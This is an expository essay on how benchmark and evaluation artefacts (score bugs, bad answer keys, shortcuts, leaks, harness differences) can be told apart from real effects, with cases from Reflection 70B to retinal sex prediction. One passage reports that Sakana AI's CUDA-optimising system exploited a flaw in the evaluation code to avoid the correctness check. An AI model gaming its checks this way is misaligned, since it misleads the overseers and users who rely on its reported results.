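On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further so that it would check its own answers. Outsiders could not reproduce his scores. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Reflection 70B no better than the older Llama 3 70B and well below the original Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but Artificial Analysis could not match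 his figures through private access either. According to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024), he acknowledged about a month after the launch that the model had not reached the scores he had reported.

Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, then published a post-mortem. He had found a bug in how the scoring code handled responses from an outside service. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the scores before and after the correction.

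| Test | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The small drop on GSM8K means that the model got six times as many questions wrong as Shumer had announced. But the bug cannot explain why outside testers found the model worse than the one it came from, because the corrected scores are still high. Some users suspected that the early online version had passed their questions on to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this, though he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour that had made them suspicious. Sceptics replied that he had had a month to train a new model to behave the same way.

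A scoring fault does more damage when a program is searching for high scores, as Feldt's aircraft brakes showed. The company Sakana AI used language models to rewrite programs for graphics chips to run faster, keeping the best versions and improving them further. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported very large speed-ups on some tasks but a modest typical gain. Outsiders failed to confirm the large speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a fault in the evaluation code that in some cases let it avoid the check for correct results (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

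The team later built a stricter test, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). When they left flawed tasks out of the old test, the average speed-up of a newer version of the system fell by about half, so some of the improvement was real. The largest speed-ups deserved the most suspicion, because a program that skips part of the work can be faster by almost any factor.

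### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of the model and seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

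Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that every number in the first test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can tell the difference. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The model's usual answer had changed, but they saw no sign that it had lost an ability to identify primes.

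The apparent collapse in programming performance had an even simpler cause. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which chat programs use to display code neatly. The researchers ran each answer with these marks included, so most of the programs failed. Once they removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version still solved 52%.

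On the programming test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reasonably replied that they had asked for only code, and that software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have broken in June. They also repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. They linked the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The March score conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was also guessing. The two teams agree only that the June version did no better than chance, so some decline on this task may have been real.

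### Wrong answer keys

*TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, shows how a strong model can expose mistakes in the answer key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected the problems from specialists, who would typically need about a day or less to solve one in their own field. Almost every answer was a number or a list of numbers that a model was unlikely to guess.

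OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had web access and could run code, at first seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answers to these problems were all correct, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can bias a score upwards, because nobody looks for wrong answers that match errors in the key. The risk is small here, since a mistaken model would rarely arrive at the same long number as a mistaken specialist, but it would be larger with multiple-choice questions. The one remaining failure, on a problem that no model solved, is also debatable. The problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

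As models improve, faults in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, so those answers reveal less about the model. Suppose that 2 questions in 100 have a wrong official answer, and that no model ever gives that answer. A model that can solve 80% of questions will have about 21.6 answers marked wrong, of which 1.6 (7%) are actually right. A model that can solve 99% will have about 3 marked wrong, of which 2 (66%) are right.

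A grader can mark a right answer wrong even when the answer key is correct. One physics benchmark gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this case in an audit of six physics benchmarks. The audit's corrections raised one model's score on one set from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly by dropping flawed questions. The unfair hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified also marked correct work as failing.

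### Puzzles without a solution

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles of increasing size to *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten disks. Results were similar on other puzzles, and many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

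Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One of Lawsen's two main objections concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had still counted every failure to solve it against the models, so even a model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero.

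Lawsen's other objection was that the answers to larger puzzles were too long for the models' token limit. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, and the Apple team wanted every move written out. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at roughly ten tokens per move is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models could use. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one. But this program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is much easier than carrying it out step by step.

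Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it. The objection about River Crossing holds, but the one about length explains fewer of the failures than it seems to. Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models had already failed at that size. They also failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

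*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only puzzles that had a solution. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. So faults in the test caused the most dramatic River Crossing failures, but the Hanoi failures were mostly real.

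But scores can really collapse on long puzzles without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move spoils the whole solution. It will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven (127 moves), 8% with eight (255 moves) and practically none with ten. Accumulated errors do not explain everything in the Apple paper, which also found that the models wrote shorter chains of thought on the hardest puzzles while they still had room for more.

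### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute about larger models. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed tasks on which small models scored about the same as guessing but models above a certain size suddenly did well. If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can predict from today's models what the next ones will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

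Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. For example, if a task has a ten-token answer, the *exact match* metric gives credit only when all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. At 90% per token, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

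| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

If accuracy per token rises steadily as models grow, the last column falls steadily, while the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump. A model with 50% accuracy per token answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so on a test of 200 questions it has an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero and appearing to have no ability.

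Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. The sudden improvement became gradual when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and larger tests showed that the small models were already better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The researchers also took image networks that nobody had thought of as showing sudden abilities and produced a sudden jump by scoring them with a strict enough metric.

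One reply is that the strict metric is often the one that matters. A bank transfer fails if even one digit of the account number is wrong. For the user, the ability does appear suddenly, and the smoother metric is mainly useful for predicting when it will.

The other reply is that some jumps remain under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, even under metrics that give partial credit. The formula p¹⁰ cannot explain such a case, because p itself is flat at first and then starts to rise. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that large models may well have emergent abilities, but that many of the reported ones probably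 came from the metric.

### The same model with different scores

Even with sound questions and a sensible metric, a score depends on the *evaluation harness*, the code that gives the model the questions, runs its answers and scores them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four widely used harnesses and found that they word the prompts for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, differently and use different settings for randomness. When Epoch AI varied both for one model, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is no wider than chance would produce, because the test has only 198 questions and the standard error is about 3 points.

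The harness matters much more when the model works as an agent, because the software around the model then determines which tools it has and how it receives instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Leading models often differ by less than that, so a ranking that takes each score from a different harness may reflect differences between the harnesses rather than the models.

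The company that runs the model can make an even larger difference. Many firms offer the same open models, and Epoch AI sent the same GPQA questions to a number of them. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the scores for the model GLM-4.6 on Epoch AI's chart at about 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst. Some of the gap came from failed requests, because Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the service still returned an error after up to three retries. Other providers cut answers off early or returned nothing. One provider did not receive the correct setting for how long another model, gpt-oss, should reason, so gpt-oss scored the same there at all three reasoning levels.

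The interface a tester uses to connect to a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a model deals with simulated customers.

These faults mostly lower scores, and they are worst for new models, which providers have had little time to set up properly. A disappointing result in the first days after a release is therefore weak evidence against the model. The faults also do not show that developers routinely exaggerate their scores. Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 closely matched the results of Epoch AI's own runs.

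## How can one tell an artefact from a real effect?

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays in every test set show pneumonia, so guessing gets 50% right. The network gets 95% right on new X-rays from the same hospital, 93% on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and 61% on X-rays from another hospital. The investigators do not yet know why. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints "PORTABLE" in the corner. The word appears on 93% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 7% of those without.

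### Rerunning the code and shuffling the labels

The easiest check is to rerun the code with several random seeds and compare some raw outputs with the official answers. This can expose a lucky seed, a wrong answer key or a scoring error, such as the formatting marks that made GPT-4's programs fail. Shortcuts and most leaks will go unnoticed, because the same flawed experiment gives the same result each time. The hospital's network, for example, scores 95% again, which confirms only that this code and these data produce that number. *Beyond Execution* (2026), which examines AI agents that run experiments, warns that a script can finish normally and report plausible figures without testing the claim.

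Checking a report against its own files can miss an error that the files share. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used a program to trace every reported number to its source. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and run log all contained the same wrong result.

The next check is to shuffle the labels among the X-rays at random and repeat the whole procedure. The X-rays can't predict random labels, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, test answers are reaching the model or the scoring code is faulty. This check can expose the error of the laboratory that picked its 20 genes before splitting its patients, because a few of the thousands of genes will match even random labels by luck, including in the test patients. But the laboratory must shuffle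 the labels before it picks the genes, because shuffling them afterwards lowers the score to chance and hides the leak.

One shuffle is not enough, because any single score is partly luck. With 99 separate shuffles, the chance that the real score beats all of them by luck is 1 in 100.

When the labels are shuffled, the hospital network's accuracy falls to 50% and it passes the test, as Wu and Zhang's criminality network did. The accuracy falls because shuffling also breaks the link between pneumonia and the word "PORTABLE". A pass shows that the real labels have some connection with the pictures, but not which part of the picture matters.

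If investigators suspect that the network relied on the word, they can test this with a modified shuffle. They shuffle the labels separately among the X-rays with the word and those without, so the word still goes with 93% of the "pneumonia" labels but the lungs no longer match them. If a network trained and tested on these labels still scores about 93%, the word is enough to explain nearly all of the original result.

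*bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for biomedical data, reports that a shuffling test reliably detected several kinds of leak in simulated samples of moderate size. The software still includes separate tools to find duplicates, features that reveal the answer, and links with the batch in which a sample was processed.

### Hiding the object and splitting the data

Investigators can also hide the object the model is supposed to use, or hide everything else. When the lungs are blacked out, the hospital network's score falls only from 95% to 93%, with chance at 50%, so it hardly needs the lungs. This conclusion holds only if the same trained network was tested on both the original and the blacked-out pictures. If the investigators had trained a new network on the blacked-out pictures, a score of 93% would show that the rest of the picture contains enough information, but not that the original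 network used it. The shape of the mask also matters, because a mask that follows the edge of the lungs still shows their outline.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested networks on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. Networks trained on whole images did well even on images without the medically relevant region, and sometimes better than on images showing only that region.

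If the score had fallen to chance, the investigators could have concluded that this network could not score above chance using only the area outside the lungs. They could not have ruled out a cue inside the masked area, such as a chest drain.

Splitting the data by patient, source or date exposes a model that recognises cases from its training data. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 pictures of 172 pieces of household and medical waste. A random split of the pictures put 155 of the objects in both the training and the test set. The researchers compared this with a split that kept all pictures of an object in the same set. The scores are F1 averaged over the 23 classes, out of 100.

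| Network | Random split | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, already trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| MobileNetV3-L, already trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained from scratch | 98.2 | 79.5 |
| Small custom network, trained from scratch | 96.9 | 81.4 |

The same leak added about 2 points to one version of MobileNetV3-L and 19 to the other, so a small effect in one model does not show that the leak is harmless in another.

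Sometimes a paper gives enough detail to reveal a bad split between training and test data. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system that recognised gestures to a rescue drone with 99% accuracy. Its data came from six people, and its developers held out 10% for testing. If the six had contributed equally, holding out one person would have taken 17% of the data, so the same people were almost certainly in both sets. Varga calls the overlap unavoidable, which is slightly too strong, since one person could have supplied only a tenth of the data. Varga worked only from the published paper, so how well the system recognises new people's gestures is unknown.

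Splitting the data by patient would not expose the fault at the hospital, because staff X-ray new patients in bed too. The word would still predict pneumonia, and the score would stay near 95%. A split by date would expose the fault only if the hospital had changed its machines or routine between the two periods.

### Testing elsewhere and altering the cue

At the other hospital, the network's accuracy is 11 points above chance instead of 45, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. If the test there used 400 X-rays, the standard error is 2.4 points, so 61% is still clearly better than chance. Whatever caused the drop, the claim that the network detects pneumonia with 95% accuracy is wrong.

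A drop in performance at a second hospital can have several causes, though. The hospital may have milder cases, a different scanner or doctors who apply the label differently. The cause was also unclear when Jahan and colleagues tested their networks on pictures from another city, Dhaka. Accuracy fell by 15 to 22 percentage points for networks already trained on ImageNet, and no network recognised any of the mango peel. The peel may look different in the two collections, but the researchers did not test this.

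A shortcut is the most likely explanation for the pneumonia network's results, because the network still scored 93% with the lungs hidden. To find out why it scores 11 points above chance at the second hospital, the investigators can black out the lungs there too. If accuracy falls from 61% to 50%, the network needs the lungs for those points, and if accuracy stays near 61%, the network is using another cue that both hospitals share. Datasets can share such cues, as the Covid-19 datasets did with the position of patients' shoulders, so passing an external test is strong evidence of a real effect but not proof.

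Altering the suspected cue is a more direct test. The investigators erase "PORTABLE" from X-rays with pneumonia and paste it onto healthy ones. They also paste in an unrelated word of the same size, in case the network reacts to any edit. If "PORTABLE" changes many predictions and the other word changes few, the network is using "PORTABLE". They can also alter the signs of disease. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that adds or removes a medical finding in a real chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If a network detects pneumonia, its prediction should change when signs of pneumonia are added or removed.

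When a model passes a test that alters one cue, the result is evidence about that cue only. Jahan and colleagues noticed that all their pictures of malta peel, a citrus waste, were small, low-quality files. They degraded pictures of other waste to see whether the networks would mistake it for malta peel. One network never did, and another did so four times. This is good evidence against that shortcut, but the test did not check whether the networks relied on backgrounds or lighting. Sorting relevance maps into groups, as SpRAy does, can suggest other cues to test.

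The last check is replication by people with other code and data. It guards against bugs in one team's program and quirks in its data, but a new team can repeat the original mistake. A model trained at a third hospital that also X-rays its sickest patients in bed might well score 95% too. John Leuner used new dating photographs to confirm that networks could predict sexual orientation, but his study left open whether they used the face or the way people present themselves. Replication is most useful when the second team changes the suspected cause, for instance by using the same machine for every patient.

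### Why relevance maps can mislead

A relevance map of the hospital's network would probably highlight the word "PORTABLE". That would be a useful hint, but relevance maps can also highlight features unrelated to the label.

A *suppressor variable* is a feature that does not itself predict the label but helps a model correct another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading.

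Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use two features:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the label, +1 for sick and −1 for healthy, and η is a disturbance unrelated to it. A model that subtracts the second feature from the first recovers the label, because x₁ − x₂ = z. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, yet x₂ alone predicts the label no better than guessing.

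Testing the model without x₂ also makes x₂ look important. Suppose η is −2, 0 or 2, equally often. The model is always right with both features, but without x₂ it must rely on whether x₁ is positive, and is right only two thirds of the time. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the patients has the same effect. Wilming and colleagues show that methods based on weights, removal or shuffling can all assign importance to a suppressor.

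For the same reason, a change in the prediction after altering a cue does not prove that the cue is a shortcut. Changing x₂ changes the prediction, although x₂ is not a shortcut. Investigators also need to check whether the cue predicts the label on its own, as "PORTABLE" does and x₂ does not.

Maps can also respond to whatever stands out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 4,800 pictures of each. In the first version, a pale watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it was on half of each, and in the third there was none. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, as their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

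The maps hardly distinguished networks trained on pictures where a watermark predicted the animal from networks trained without that link. With five mapping methods, the watermarked area typically got about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training or been equally common on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which does not use the network, gave similar maps.

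Clark and colleagues argue that discoveries such as that of the tag on the horse photographs need another look, because a line of text stands out anyway. But they tested only one common type of network, with default settings. The horse maps also differed between two classifiers given the same kind of pictures, so they cannot have depended on the pictures alone. The tests that erased or moved the tag do not depend on a map.

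### Can language models find the flaws?

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (April 2026), Varga gave the paper on drone gestures to six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and the test set. But the prompt asked whether the procedure was free from data leakage, and Varga tested no sound paper, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Models asked to find faults tend to report them even in sound work. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims "for any statistical issues", and all of them criticised every valid claim.

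In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, including clean ones, and could only feed in invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and nearly always listed it first. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

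However, Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Of its reports that a program could check, 60% failed the predefined test. Most of those described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well Astra would find an unexpected one.

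False alarms were a bigger problem when Dong had a language model read scientific code eight times. The model flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 programs were faulty, it would flag about 73 of the faulty ones and 324 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five flags would be right. But some of the "correct" programs departed from their instructions, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower.

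Judging the design of an experiment is also difficult for language models. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiments from published machine learning papers and added one flaw to a copy of each. When Claude Opus 5 compared the two versions, it picked the sound one in both orders of presentation 77.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each design separately, as a reviewer would have to, it preferred the sound one in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These figures probably understate its ability, because the researchers removed many easy pairs and estimate that 14% of the rest were not valid.

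Only 2.8% of the planted flaws were leaks, so the overall figures are weak evidence about leakage. One model noticed a leak but preferred the flawed design because its description disclosed the leak. Naming the type of flaw helped the models considerably, which may partly explain why all six succeeded on the gesture paper.

Missing information is harder to notice than a visible mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. AI reviewers may similarly fail to notice when a paper does not mention how its developers split the data. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a similar test with 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, reports false alarm rates below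 10% for most systems on clean copies.

When the code is available, ordinary software can search it for leaks. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a 2022 program that detected three types of leak with 92.9% accuracy: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of the test set, and pre-processing on both sets together. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) builds on that program and uses a language model to suggest corrections. Neither tool would have helped the hospital, because its code was sound and the fault was in the corner of the X-rays.

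## Which surprising findings survived the search for artefacts?

Informed people had good reason to suspect a leak, a shortcut or a bug behind each of the findings below, but the effect remained when the suspected cause was removed. Several effects turned out to be smaller or narrower than the first reports suggested, and some still have no full explanation.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do. In external tests, the networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

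As in the pneumonia study, the models could have been relying on differences between hospitals, because the share of Black patients ranged from 6% to 72% across the datasets. But their predictions of race remained accurate when the researchers used images from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

Differences in build or disease were another possibility. The researchers therefore tried to predict race from those facts alone, without the image.

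| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

They also degraded the images. Shrinking the chest X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the network did better than chance. In most cases, it did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. It still worked after a filter removed everything except fine texture, leaving no anatomy a person could recognise.

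A signal present throughout the image is hard to attribute to one organ. If it came partly from the machine's settings, one would also expect to find it throughout the image, since the hospital's signature in the pneumonia study was present in most regions. Gichoya and colleagues replied that in two of their datasets all patients had gone through the same process in the same places, "presumably independently of race". William Lotter examined that assumption in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (2024). Using two popular datasets, he found that technical factors in how staff take and process an X-ray influence the predicted race, and that this partly reflects differences between groups in the original data.

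So image acquisition explains some of the signal, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. In one conflicting result, Jabbour and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays from another hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect this was due to how that team trained its network, but they couldn't check without access to the data. The ability is real in several large datasets, but its mechanism is still unknown.

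### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists do no better than chance at this, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

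Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) replicated the finding in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their figures. They trained a network on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a British health study, and got an AUC of 0.93. The network was right for 88.8% of one sex and 83.6% of the other, an average of 86.2%. The average fell to 78.1% on photographs from elsewhere. This loss of about a fifth of the network's advantage over guessing suggests that it relied partly on cues specific to the UK Biobank photographs, but most of the effect remained.

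Munk and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs of the retina and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans made with a different instrument, so a quirk of the photographic camera cannot fully explain the result.

It is less clear where the information lies. Korot's team found that the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, mattered to their network, while Munk's team pointed to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Heat maps did not identify the features that Poplin's network used. Eye size may contribute, since men's eyes are slightly longer on average and networks can estimate an eye's length from a photograph. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, still calls the features "elusive".

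### Test sets that everyone had used for years

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same few public test sets. Because each team could keep whatever scored best, many people expected that much of the apparent progress was luck on those particular pictures.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new pictures for a broad range of networks. They did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), where accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

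The researchers concluded that this drop did not show that the field had overfitted to its tests, although later papers often cite it as proof that it had. The ranking of the models was almost the same on the new pictures, and newer models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost the least. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test was accompanied by a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If the gains had come from luck or from fitting the old test, the gain on the new test would have been less than a point.

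Luck could hardly have produced a drop of that size anyway. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 points, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 equally good models would raise the score by only about half a point.

The researchers thought accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. They had shown each picture to several paid workers, recorded what share agreed that it showed the intended object, and tried to match the new pictures to the old ones on this share. When they instead kept only the new pictures with the highest agreement, the drop disappeared.

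Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. If 8 out of 10 workers accept a picture, it may be one that 80% of all people would accept, or one that 70% would accept and that happened to get a generous group. Such lucky pictures were more common among the new candidates, because these came from a poorer pool. The new test was therefore harder than the original, even though their measured acceptance rates matched. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average remained unexplained.

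Most of the famous drop in scores was an artefact of how the team had assembled the new test. The surprising finding that survived is that years of reusing the old test did so little harm.

Competitions on the website Kaggle show the same thing. Entrants can see their score on a public test set during the competition, but a hidden set decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason is that models' scores are correlated, which limits how much picking the luckiest model can inflate the public score, but neither the finding nor this explanation applies to contamination.

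### Networks that memorise and still work

Statistics courses have long taught that a model with far more adjustable numbers than training examples will memorise the examples and fail on new ones. Neural networks usually have far more, yet they work on new examples. A common explanation was that their design or training somehow prevented them from memorising.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures a random label and trained standard networks on them. The networks learned every label. Their accuracy on the test pictures was about 10%, which is chance with ten classes and suggests that the random labels contained no information about the pictures. With the true labels, the same kind of network got well over 80% of the test pictures right. The networks could even learn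 labels for pictures made of random noise.

The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, and the networks in the experiment had more than a million. This explains how they could learn random labels, but not why a network that can memorise anything learns something general from real ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave part of the answer in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, where they found that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns before they memorise individual cases.

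A related surprise is *double descent*. Courses teach that as a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. This does happen, but if the model grows past the point where it can fit every training example exactly, the error falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2019, and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found it in large image networks in *Deep Double Descent* the same year.

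A model simple enough to calculate by hand has the same peak. Suppose that we fit a weighted sum of d random, independent features to n examples, and choose the smallest weights whenever many solutions fit equally well. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², the average extra error it causes on new cases is

σ² × d / (n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1, and

σ² × n / (d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1.

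| Features (d), with n = 100 and σ² = 1 | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 features, essentially only one set of weights fits all 100 examples, and those weights must take extreme values to fit the noise too. Countless sets of weights fit the examples when there are 1,000 features, and the solution with the smallest weights spreads the noise across many features. That solution can also shrink the real signal, so 1,000 features may not be the best choice overall.

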